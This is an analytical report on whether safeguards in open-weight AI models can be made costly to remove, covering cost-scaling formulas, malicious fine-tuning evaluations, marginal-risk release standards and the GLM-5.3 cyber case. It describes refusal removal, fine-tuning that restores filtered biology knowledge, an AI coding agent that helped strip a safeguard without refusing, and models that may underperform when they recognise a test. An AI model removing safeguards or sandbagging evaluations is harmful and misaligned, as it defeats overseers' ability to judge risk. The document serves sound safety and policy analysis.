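In the formula C = C₀(N/N₀)^k, C₀ is the cost of undoing a safeguard on a model with N₀ parameters, C is the cost of undoing the same kind of safeguard on a model with N parameters, and k determines how quickly the cost grows with model size. If k is 1, the safeguard on a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to undo. If k is 2, it costs a hundred times as much, and if k is 0.5, about three times as much.

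Now suppose the cost falls by a factor of r every year. The safeguard stays out of reach of an attacker with budget B for t years if

C ≥ B · r^t

A safeguard meant to hold for three years against an attacker with $10,000 must cost more than that to break today, because costs fall over time. Three years might be long enough to put other defences in place. If only hardware improves (r = 1.4), costs fall 2.7-fold over that period, so the safeguard has to cost about $27,000 to break today. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed threefold each year (r = 4.2), costs fall 74-fold, and the required cost today rises to about $740,000.

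Combining the two formulas gives the smallest k that would be enough:

k = log(B · r^t / C₀) / log(N/N₀)

The table shows this value for three starting costs at 7 billion parameters and three model sizes, the largest being that of Kimi K3.

| Cost to break at 7 billion | 70 billion, r = 1.4 | 70 billion, r = 4.2 | 700 billion, r = 1.4 | 700 billion, r = 4.2 | 2.8 trillion, r = 1.4 | 2.8 trillion, r = 4.2 |
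|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

At 70 billion parameters, even a safeguard that cost 50 times the *Deep Ignorance* figure to break would need k to be about 1.9 under the faster decline. Very large models look better protected. If k is 1 and the starting cost is $200, breaking a safeguard on a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost $80,000 today. That cost would stay above $10,000 for about six years at the slower rate of decline and 17 months at the faster one.

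The rate of decline also determines how much longer a better safeguard protects. Making a safeguard ten times as expensive to break adds almost seven years of protection if r is 1.4, but only about 19 months if r is 4.2.

### Is $200 the right starting point?

The filtered models resisted the whole 10,000-step attack, which cost $200. A successful attack could cost more.

But $200 may be too high an estimate for the computing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed would finish in about nine hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median rental price for chips of that generation at $1.60 an hour in November 2026, so the bill would be about $14. The $200 figure leaves plenty of room for slow software and failed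 runs.

Other attacks have worked much faster, including the one that took 126 steps on a strictly filtered model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports a similar result for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, whose developers had filtered viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The 7-billion-parameter version regained the lost ability in less than an hour on one H100.

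Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering caused the resistance at all. The same model can be written as different sets of weights that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the published version of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model got 58.5% of its training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. With a different but equivalent set of weights, the filtered model reached 69.3%. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that this kind of training "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect".

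Their results don't fully support that conclusion. A model can memorise its training questions, so questions it has not seen are a better test. On those, the filtered model improved from 45.3% to 54.0% when the form of its weights changed, but the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. Three runs of each are too few to tell whether the remaining gap is real. The attack was also short, so it is weak evidence of how the two models would compare after thousands of steps. Still, a cost estimate based on one form of the weights could be much too high if an attacker can choose a form that makes the attack easier.

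### Does resistance grow with model size?

The compute needed for an attack is roughly the compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Compute per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses. So k is 1 if larger models need the same amount of fine-tuning text, more than 1 if they need more, and less than 1 if they need less.

The cost of undoing a safeguard probably rises more slowly than model size. Larger models learn more from each example, and they may be able to fill gaps in their knowledge from related subjects. Many very large models also use only part of their weights for each token, so the cost per token grows more slowly than the total number of parameters.

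Refusal training does not seem to be harder to undo in larger models. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, 64 harmful examples were enough to give a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller Qwen model. If the number of examples needed does not rise with size, k is at most about 1, and the starting cost of undoing refusals is tiny.

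Rathi and Radford provide the best evidence on filtering, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They gave each model pretraining text in proportion to its size, so pretraining compute grew with the square of the parameter count. If undoing the filter always took the same share of that compute, k would be 2. The share fell as the models grew, so k was below 2, but they did not report a value. If the share fell in inverse proportion to size, k would be 1.

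They also compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing their strongest token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, while undoing the filtering of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much.

However, they counted a filter as undone when the model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. This standard is harder for a larger model to meet, because its unfiltered counterpart knows more. An attacker only needs a certain level of dangerous ability, which a large model might reach well before it matches its counterpart. The value of k that matters for misuse is therefore probably lower than the one their experiment would give. Kimi K3 is also about 1,500 times the size of their largest model, so a small error in k would greatly change the estimate. If the cost is $200 at 7 billion parameters, the estimate for Kimi K3 is $4,000 if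 k is 0.5 and $1.6 million if k is 1.5.

Casper and colleagues think it is still unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier to misuse.

### How fast do costs fall?

The figure of 1.4 for hardware is slightly low. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, breaking a safeguard would have to cost about $33,000 today for the cost to stay above $10,000 for three years.

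That estimate uses purchase prices, but an attacker would probably rent. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40% as demand for AI services surged. Sarı finds that the median price for chips of the H100's generation rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, while the median for the newest rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though the newest chips do more work per hour. So the price of renting the same kind of chip may have fallen little or not at all for two years. A developer can't count on this lasting, since it depends on a shortage.

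Estimates for algorithms vary much more. The threefold figure comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, which found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar estimates: a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a finding of about threefold in *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last estimate measures the cost of running models rather than training them, so it supports the Epoch AI figure less than it appears to.

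A newer opinion piece, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold progress a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, combined with the 49% improvement in hardware, a safeguard would have to cost $33 million to break today.

But these estimates measure the falling cost of training a new model to a given level, and some of that progress doesn't help an attacker who already has a model's weights. A more efficient network design, for example, doesn't make an old model cheaper to fine-tune. Better training data does help the attacker, and Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the progress. For a public model, the cost of undoing the safeguard probably falls about as fast as hardware gets cheaper, with occasional large, sudden drops when someone finds a better attack.

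### The cost of starting again

Algorithmic progress more directly lowers the price of training an equivalent model from scratch. That price caps the circumvention cost, since nobody has a reason to pay more to undo a safeguard. Proud and Fram therefore aim to make recovery as expensive as possible rather than impossible.

Suppose a leading model costs $300 million to train today. The table shows what an equivalent model would cost in three years under different assumptions.

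| Progress assumed | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.4-fold | $109 million |
| Hardware and threefold better algorithms | 4.2-fold | $4 million |
| 49% better hardware and tenfold better algorithms | 15-fold | about $90,000 |

Some estimates of progress are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least computing power, and combines the trends using subjective weights. Over three years, a 60-fold yearly improvement would cut the $300 million training cost to about $1,400. It is hard to believe that anyone will train a model like today's best for that price in 2029, so these rates probably can't continue for long or apply at every scale.

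Epoch AI offers a reason for the second doubt. Many improvements save more computing in large training runs than in small ones. In one comparison, a modern network design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A person with $10,000 may therefore benefit much less from the industry's progress than a company training a frontier-level model.

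The ceiling starts lower for specialised biology models because they cost less to train. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. At that price, no safeguard could impose a computing cost of more than $50,000, since an attacker could train an equivalent model instead. The larger version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, cost an estimated $10 million to train. If the cost of training an equivalent fell 4.2-fold a year, it would drop below $100,000 in a little over three years. With hardware improvements alone, that would take almost 14 years.

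The most an attacker would need to spend is probably well below the cost of full training, because most of that cost goes toward general abilities that the published model already has. The strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter removed about 8.5% of the documents. If these were of average length, an attacker could train the model on all of them for less than a tenth of the original cost, and most were harmless, so the attacker might not need them all. If 300 million tokens cost $200, training that model on the full 550 billion would cost about $370,000, and training it on the removed documents would cost about $31,000. A starting cost of $10,000, as in the last row of the first table, would be about a third of that $31,000.

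Distillation can be another shortcut. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the computing. But an attacker would need a teacher with the dangerous skill, and closed models usually refuse to demonstrate it.

### Would computing be the real obstacle?

The formula covers only computing costs, and many people would face other obstacles first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

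AI agents are reducing the skill needed to undo a safeguard. In March 2026, Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to fine-tune Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had left out. This took a weekend and about $760, and the agent didn't refuse any requests. James Black, a biosecurity expert, had earlier spent several weeks on similar work, but without some helpful code that other researchers later published.

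The model became better at predicting the viruses it was trained on, but its improvement on viruses it hadn't seen was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues consider the danger low because other public models already do better. Still, their experiment shows that someone can buy much of the missing expertise cheaply, and that the price will probably fall as agents improve. It also shows that the price of one successful run underestimates the cost of an attack, because a beginner also pays for mistakes.

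In biology, laboratory work may be a bigger obstacle than either skill with models or computing. Someone who can't afford $10,000 of computing probably can't afford the equipment, materials and trained people that a biological weapon would require, and a group that can afford those won't be deterred by the computing bill. A $10,000 barrier might therefore stop very few people who could otherwise carry out an attack. It could matter more in hacking, which needs no laboratory, but hacking is also the skill that developers have found hardest to remove from models.

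Data may also be scarce. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the Protein Data Bank, the collection of protein structures that AlphaFold 2 depended on, cost about $12 billion. If a dangerous ability requires data that isn't public, cheaper computing won't make up for the missing data. They therefore recommend restricting access to new data on dangerous pathogens and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Both measures would work even if the model's safeguard failed.

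If people share an altered model, only one of them has to pay to break its safeguard. If a thousand people split a $740,000 cost, each would pay $740. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their refusals removed, but this doesn't show that people would publish a model retrained for weapons work just as freely, since someone planning an attack might prefer to keep it secret. A model retrained for hacking has more potential customers, and people were already offering such versions of GLM-5.3 in October.

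The largest uncertainty is what ability the $200 would restore. That estimate is based on scores on multiple-choice questions, which can improve without the model becoming able to guide a long project. Restoring a practically useful skill might take far more data and training, or it might take less than the formula suggests if the model is very capable and lacks only a few facts. None of these studies measured the cost of restoring a real weapons-related skill to a frontier-level model.

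## How can a developer find out the worst a released model could do?

A worst-case fine-tuning test can give a developer some idea of what others could make a model do by tampering with it. Before release, the developer trains a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, measures what the copy can do and keeps it private. OpenAI established this method in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and called it malicious fine-tuning.

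Reports on earlier open-weight models often estimated possible harm from how readily the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's account of its test, that such figures describe only the version the developer publishes, which an attacker can change. Refusals can also hide an ability completely. On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer, but after OpenAI trained it further, it scored above the human experts, who got about 20%.

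### How the test works

The developer first decides which attacker to imitate. OpenAI imagined a group with machine-learning skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such a group could do a lot of further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The next step is to remove the model's refusals without damaging its other abilities. OpenAI got the refusal rate close to zero while the model kept its scores on general science questions. Testers have to check that the model has kept its abilities. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much ability a model could lose, some models gave answers that looked very harmful but had probably become too weak to give practical help.

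The developer then trains the model on the dangerous subject and gives it tools an attacker would use, such as a web browser or a command line. Finally, it tests the altered model and other models on tasks kept out of the training. A score on laboratory questions is hard to interpret without the score of a model whose risks the developer has already assessed.

For OpenAI that model was o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

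### What OpenAI found

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering public and in-house biology questions. OpenAI also built a set of laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for the model to find, because the model was furthest behind experts at this skill.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser. On a new test based on experts' unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models even before the extra training.

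Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The specialist training may have added little because the model was already close to the limit of its ability, or because OpenAI's data was too limited. Wallace and colleagues list their small training sets among the study's weaknesses.

They also checked the effect of OpenAI's filtering, which had cut several biology datasets by about half. Gpt-oss did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this cut. The filtering therefore seems to have made little difference.

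OpenAI trained the model to hack using 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a flaw to find hidden text. The model had a command line, security software and a browser that blocked websites with the solutions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model failed unless it received hints.

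OpenAI tried several other methods, such as training on successful solutions and having the model choose among possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

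OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models but did not substantially advance them, which contributed to the decision to release it. This conclusion is more convincing because the other open models had not been given the same training as gpt-oss, so the test probably exaggerated its lead over them. The comparison with o3 depends on how accurately OpenAI had judged o3. In biology there was little room for error, since the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High.

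### How later tests compare

Thinking Machines published the clearest repeat in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). To estimate what its Inkling models could do without safeguards, the company trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and tested those versions. It reported that they offered no new help with hacking or weapons compared with existing open models.

Thinking Machines described removing refusals, measuring and comparing, but no further training in biology or hacking. It did not publish the altered models' scores or how much computing it used. It may have done more than it described, but on the public record its test was much less demanding than OpenAI's.

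Meta did not try malicious fine-tuning when it assessed its open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, which is a weak assumption when altered copies circulate so freely. Meta says it intends to try such fine-tuning in future.

In Meta's tests, its own model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges and gpt-oss-120b solved 11, but gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard ones. In several cases it described a general strategy without carrying it out, which Meta thinks may have been a mild form of refusal. If so, the test partly measured willingness, and removing the refusals from both models could change the ranking.

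Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, has endorsed stronger testing in principle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step and treats ordinary test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### What tampering reveals that prompts miss

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares searching for clever prompts, which a developer might hope would save money, with tampering, which changes a model's weights or internal activity. The study tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose developers had tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores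 25%.

| Method of removal | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering restored most of the knowledge in models treated with circuit breaking, although testing with prompts alone would have suggested that nearly all of it was gone. TAR held up better against tampering, but its models had difficulty producing fluent text. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, so this kind of check needs little data and computing. The tampering attacks generally took less computing than the leading prompt attacks.

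Che and colleagues also asked how well a model's weakness to one attack predicts its weakness to another. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation across the eleven attacks, so different attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses. A single pattern would have explained all of the variation if every attack worked on the same models.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then supplied a prompt attack that most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, which is also useful for closed models.

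Predicting the exact result is harder. Che and colleagues used the results of some attacks to estimate how well the strongest prompt attack would work. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. Even the higher correlation leaves about 31% of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.83²).

For open weights, the more worrying result is that the harmful fine-tuning attacks differed considerably, so a model that resists one may not resist another. The 65 models are also weaker evidence than they sound, because nearly all were snapshots from eight training methods applied to the same original model. The team repeated the work on nine models trained to refuse, but that was too few to show whether tampering results reliably predicted prompt results.

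### Why the result is a lower bound

The condition for a safe release concerns the worst result over every affordable attack, A(B), and every question format, F. A test covers only some of them. Leaving rounding aside:

max M_f(a(θ)) over what the testers tried ≤ max M_f(a(θ)) over A(B) and F at release ≤ max M_f(a(θ)) over A(B) and F later

The first step holds because the best of a few attacks cannot beat the best of all of them. The second holds because attackers keep the old methods and gain new ones, and the same budget usually buys more computing over time. Random error can push a measured score above the true one, but tests still generally underestimate the worst a model could do.

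Later training methods can bring out abilities that nobody could have measured at release. In September 2024 Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Early the next year, *s1*, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, described fine-tuning it on 1,000 worked examples of long reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The original model solved 8 of 30 problems from a difficult mathematics competition, and the fine-tuned model solved 17. Two of those depended on a technique that made the model think for longer. The worked examples came from a Google model released three months after Qwen2.5, so no one could have used them to test Qwen2.5 before its release.

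Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates the danger more directly. Within about three months of releasing the weights, Moonshot had trained the model further and raised its score on the company's exploit test from 33.3% to 81.0%. Few attackers could match Moonshot's resources, but anyone could start from the same weights. If a safe release had required a score below 50% on that test, K3 would have passed in July, even though a model built from the same weights exceeded that limit three months later.

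The gpt-oss study's own results contained a warning of this kind. The model usually failed at hacking for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and developers were already working hard to fix those weaknesses for ordinary purposes. AISI also noted in July 2026 that a record of a failed attack may not show whether the model lacked hacking skill or just couldn't sustain a long plan. If the problem was sustaining a plan, better general training or supporting software could make the model dangerous without teaching it anything new about security.

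Testers also run out of time and money. OpenAI used fairly simple tools and had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited government testers to selected tests, and they based their overall estimate of its ability on ExploitBench alone, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The tests are imperfect substitutes for real attacks. Meta's tests limited each attempt to 15 minutes and did not include a realistic company network with defenders. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions about steps where people often get stuck. A model might do badly on such tests and still help someone cause harm in a way they didn't cover. A good score on written questions also doesn't prove that a beginner could do the laboratory work with the model's help. A test result is therefore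 a lower bound on what the model could score, and only a rough guide to the harm it could do.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it can. Thinking Machines had the research organisation Apollo Research look for this awareness in Inkling. Fine-tuning should reduce the problem, because it rewards the model for succeeding, but it may not help if the model also holds back during training.

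### How to make the result more informative

A developer could publish the full curve of the model's ability against money spent, along with the final score. If the score has stopped rising after several large increases in spending, it is probably close to the most that current methods can achieve. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, the model could probably score higher with more spending.

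Using a wider range of attacks would also help, ideally with several teams working separately. In Che and colleagues' study, the combinations that predicted best usually included attacks from different families. Using several measures of harmfulness would help too, because a single score can miss part of the change. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in their main harmfulness score had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases in three others.

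Testers can also measure how good their methods are by trying them on "password-locked" models, which researchers have built to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Because the testers know the model's true ability, they can see how much of it their methods recover without the password. A team that recovered 95% would have much better grounds for trusting a low score on a new model than a team that recovered half. This check would expose poor testing, but it wouldn't show how much more ability future methods could bring out.

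Models being compared need the same treatment. OpenAI could not afford to retrain every rival, which was acceptable for testing whether gpt-oss stood out. It would be a problem for a developer trying to show that its model was weaker than one already available, because the rival's score without retraining might be far below its real limit.

Developers could also repeat old tests with new methods. Testing gpt-oss again with the training techniques of late 2026 would show how much the 2025 result underestimated what the model could do. Repeating this for several models would give a rough idea of how much margin to leave, which is otherwise mostly guesswork. Che and colleagues compare leaving such a margin to designing a building for several times its expected load. Tse and colleagues likewise want lower limits for open weights than for closed models.

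## Is it enough that a release adds little to what is already public?

A worst-case test gives a developer a score, but the developer still has to decide how high a score is acceptable. A common answer is to compare the model with what people can already download. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

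Thinking Machines applied this standard to its Inkling models in July 2026. Because more capable models were already available, the company mainly considered whether publishing Inkling would add "material incremental risk" beyond that from existing open-weight models. Its tests put Inkling about level with existing models, and the company noted that defenders were already dealing with models at least as capable. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

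The company called such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising and running it, would make a harmful ability easier to use. A model that runs on a laptop puts an ability within reach of far more people than a model with the same score that needs eight data-centre chips.

### Why compare with what already exists?

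If criminals can already download a model that writes exploits, withholding a second model with the same skill would prevent very little crime, and honest users would lose whatever the second model does better. On this view, a developer should be responsible for the difference its decision makes.

Comparing a new model with public ones is also easier to do well than estimating the total harm it could cause. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a hacking test into a number of victims, but a tester can give two models the same tasks and see which does better. If the tasks are unrealistically easy, both scores will be too high, but much of the error cancels out in the comparison.

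Even a model that is ahead of every other open-weight model may add risk only temporarily. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If another developer would have published an equally capable model three months later, the early release adds only three months of harm.

### How the accepted level can rise

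The main objection is that a developer who considers only the added risk never has to decide whether the existing risk is acceptable. The invented sequence of releases below scores each model by the share of simulated attacks it can complete. The developers treat a rise of less than five percentage points as immaterial.

| Release | Attacks completed | Rise over the best public model | Basis for the decision |
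|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | – | Developer judges 20% acceptable |
| B | 24% | 4 points | Rise is immaterial |
| C | 28% | 4 points | Rise is immaterial |
| D | 45% | 17 points | Developer has no such standard |
| E | 45% | 0 points | Adds nothing |
| F | 49% | 4 points | Rise is immaterial |

Only A's developer decided that a level of danger was acceptable, and the public level has since more than doubled. Small steps account for 12 points of the rise, and one careless release accounts for the other 17. The developers of B, C, E and F all applied their standard honestly. A standard that allowed no rise at all would have been hard to apply, because with 100 test tasks per model, chance alone often produces a difference of four points.

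The actual increases in 2026 look more like D. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, published in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. In July, Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 and scored 32% on ExploitBench. In August, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, based on its own test run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated networks.

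Moonshot has a looser aim than Thinking Machines. It tries not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If that frontier includes closed models, as the wording suggests, the aim rules out very little. AISI has found closed models ahead since it began tracking these abilities in 2023, so every open-weight model it tested would have met this aim.

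Whether K3.1 Pro added anything depends on which models it is compared with. Some closed models were better at hacking, so it met Moonshot's aim. But no earlier open-weight model had done as well in AISI's tests, so by Thinking Machines' standard it did add something. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", according to The Next Web. Comparing abilities alone leaves out the safeguards around a closed model.

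The argument can also become circular. If three companies are each about to publish an equally dangerous model, each can truthfully say that its own release will add little risk, because the other two will publish anyway. All three then publish, and their releases together cause all of the added risk.

Developers could avoid some of this by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models that were public on a certain date, or by also setting an absolute limit on dangerous performance, though somebody would have to choose that limit. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework reviewed the hacking risks of certain closed models but apparently did not cover open ones.

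### What happened with GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, Axios reported.

Z.ai's own figures suggested that GLM-5.3 was excellent at finding flaws but less good at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to vetted organisations. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 led by 78.0% to 54.4%. In a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

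Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the two-week wait a temporary guardrail and contrasts it with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using the models best at exploiting flaws.

On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own assessment twelve days later. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, succeeded in 56 (13.7%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

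Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Lawfare, a website about national security and law, repeats a claim by an anonymous source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. But other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

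*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests run by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 realistic attack scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a different test, the model had to find flaws planted in public code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, it had relied partly on code it remembered from training, so high scores on public code may exaggerate how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar software.

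GLM-5.3 was clearly ahead of earlier open-weight models, so its release would not have met the standard that Thinking Machines used for Inkling. It would have met Moonshot's standard, because Mythos 5 was better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. Releasing the weights also raised the baseline for every later developer.

### What can a lack of reported attacks show?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026) that the alarm was exaggerated. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. If Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, Lambert wrote, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

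This is a fair challenge to people who predicted disaster. If hospitals and power stations had stopped working across a country, everyone would have noticed, even if investigators couldn't tell which model the attackers used. A month without such events is some evidence against the most dramatic forecasts.

It reveals much less about ordinary crime, because investigators can often work out what an intruder did but not which model helped to write the code. Saxe notes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that Anthropic has published reports on hackers who used Claude. Anthropic can see what people ask its hosted models, whereas Z.ai can't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy of one of its models.

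The lack of reports that criminals have used GLM-5.3 in serious attacks is stronger evidence that they haven't if such attacks were likely to become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that criminals have used it this way at 50%. If there was an 80% chance that the public would have heard about such attacks by now, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to 17%. If there was only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to 47%. Attackers also need time to prepare, so hearing nothing in the first few weeks after release is weaker evidence than hearing nothing for a year.

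Other releases that were not followed by disaster are similarly weak evidence. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could police its use.

Lambert soon became less confident, after a run of critical software vulnerabilities in late October that people called "Black October" and then an enormous theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the costly period ahead.

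Neither event settles the dispute. A vulnerability report shows that somebody found a flaw, and the finder is often a defender. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but a security executive told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026). These details are little evidence that open-weight models caused the theft.

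Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. So the model can produce a usable part of a real attack, although Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

### Can defences outside the model make up the difference?

If public models are going to become more dangerous anyway, society could try to limit the harm that people can do with them. Tom Uren argued in Lawfare in June 2026 that governments should prepare for anyone being able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own computer, because keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

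The same model can help both attackers and defenders in hacking. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects defenders to gain more because there are far more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI may add less to what they can do. Criminals have also had AI tools for deceiving people for several years and have not transformed their methods. Saxe wants American companies to publish more open-weight models, despite regarding GLM-5.2 as a security emergency.

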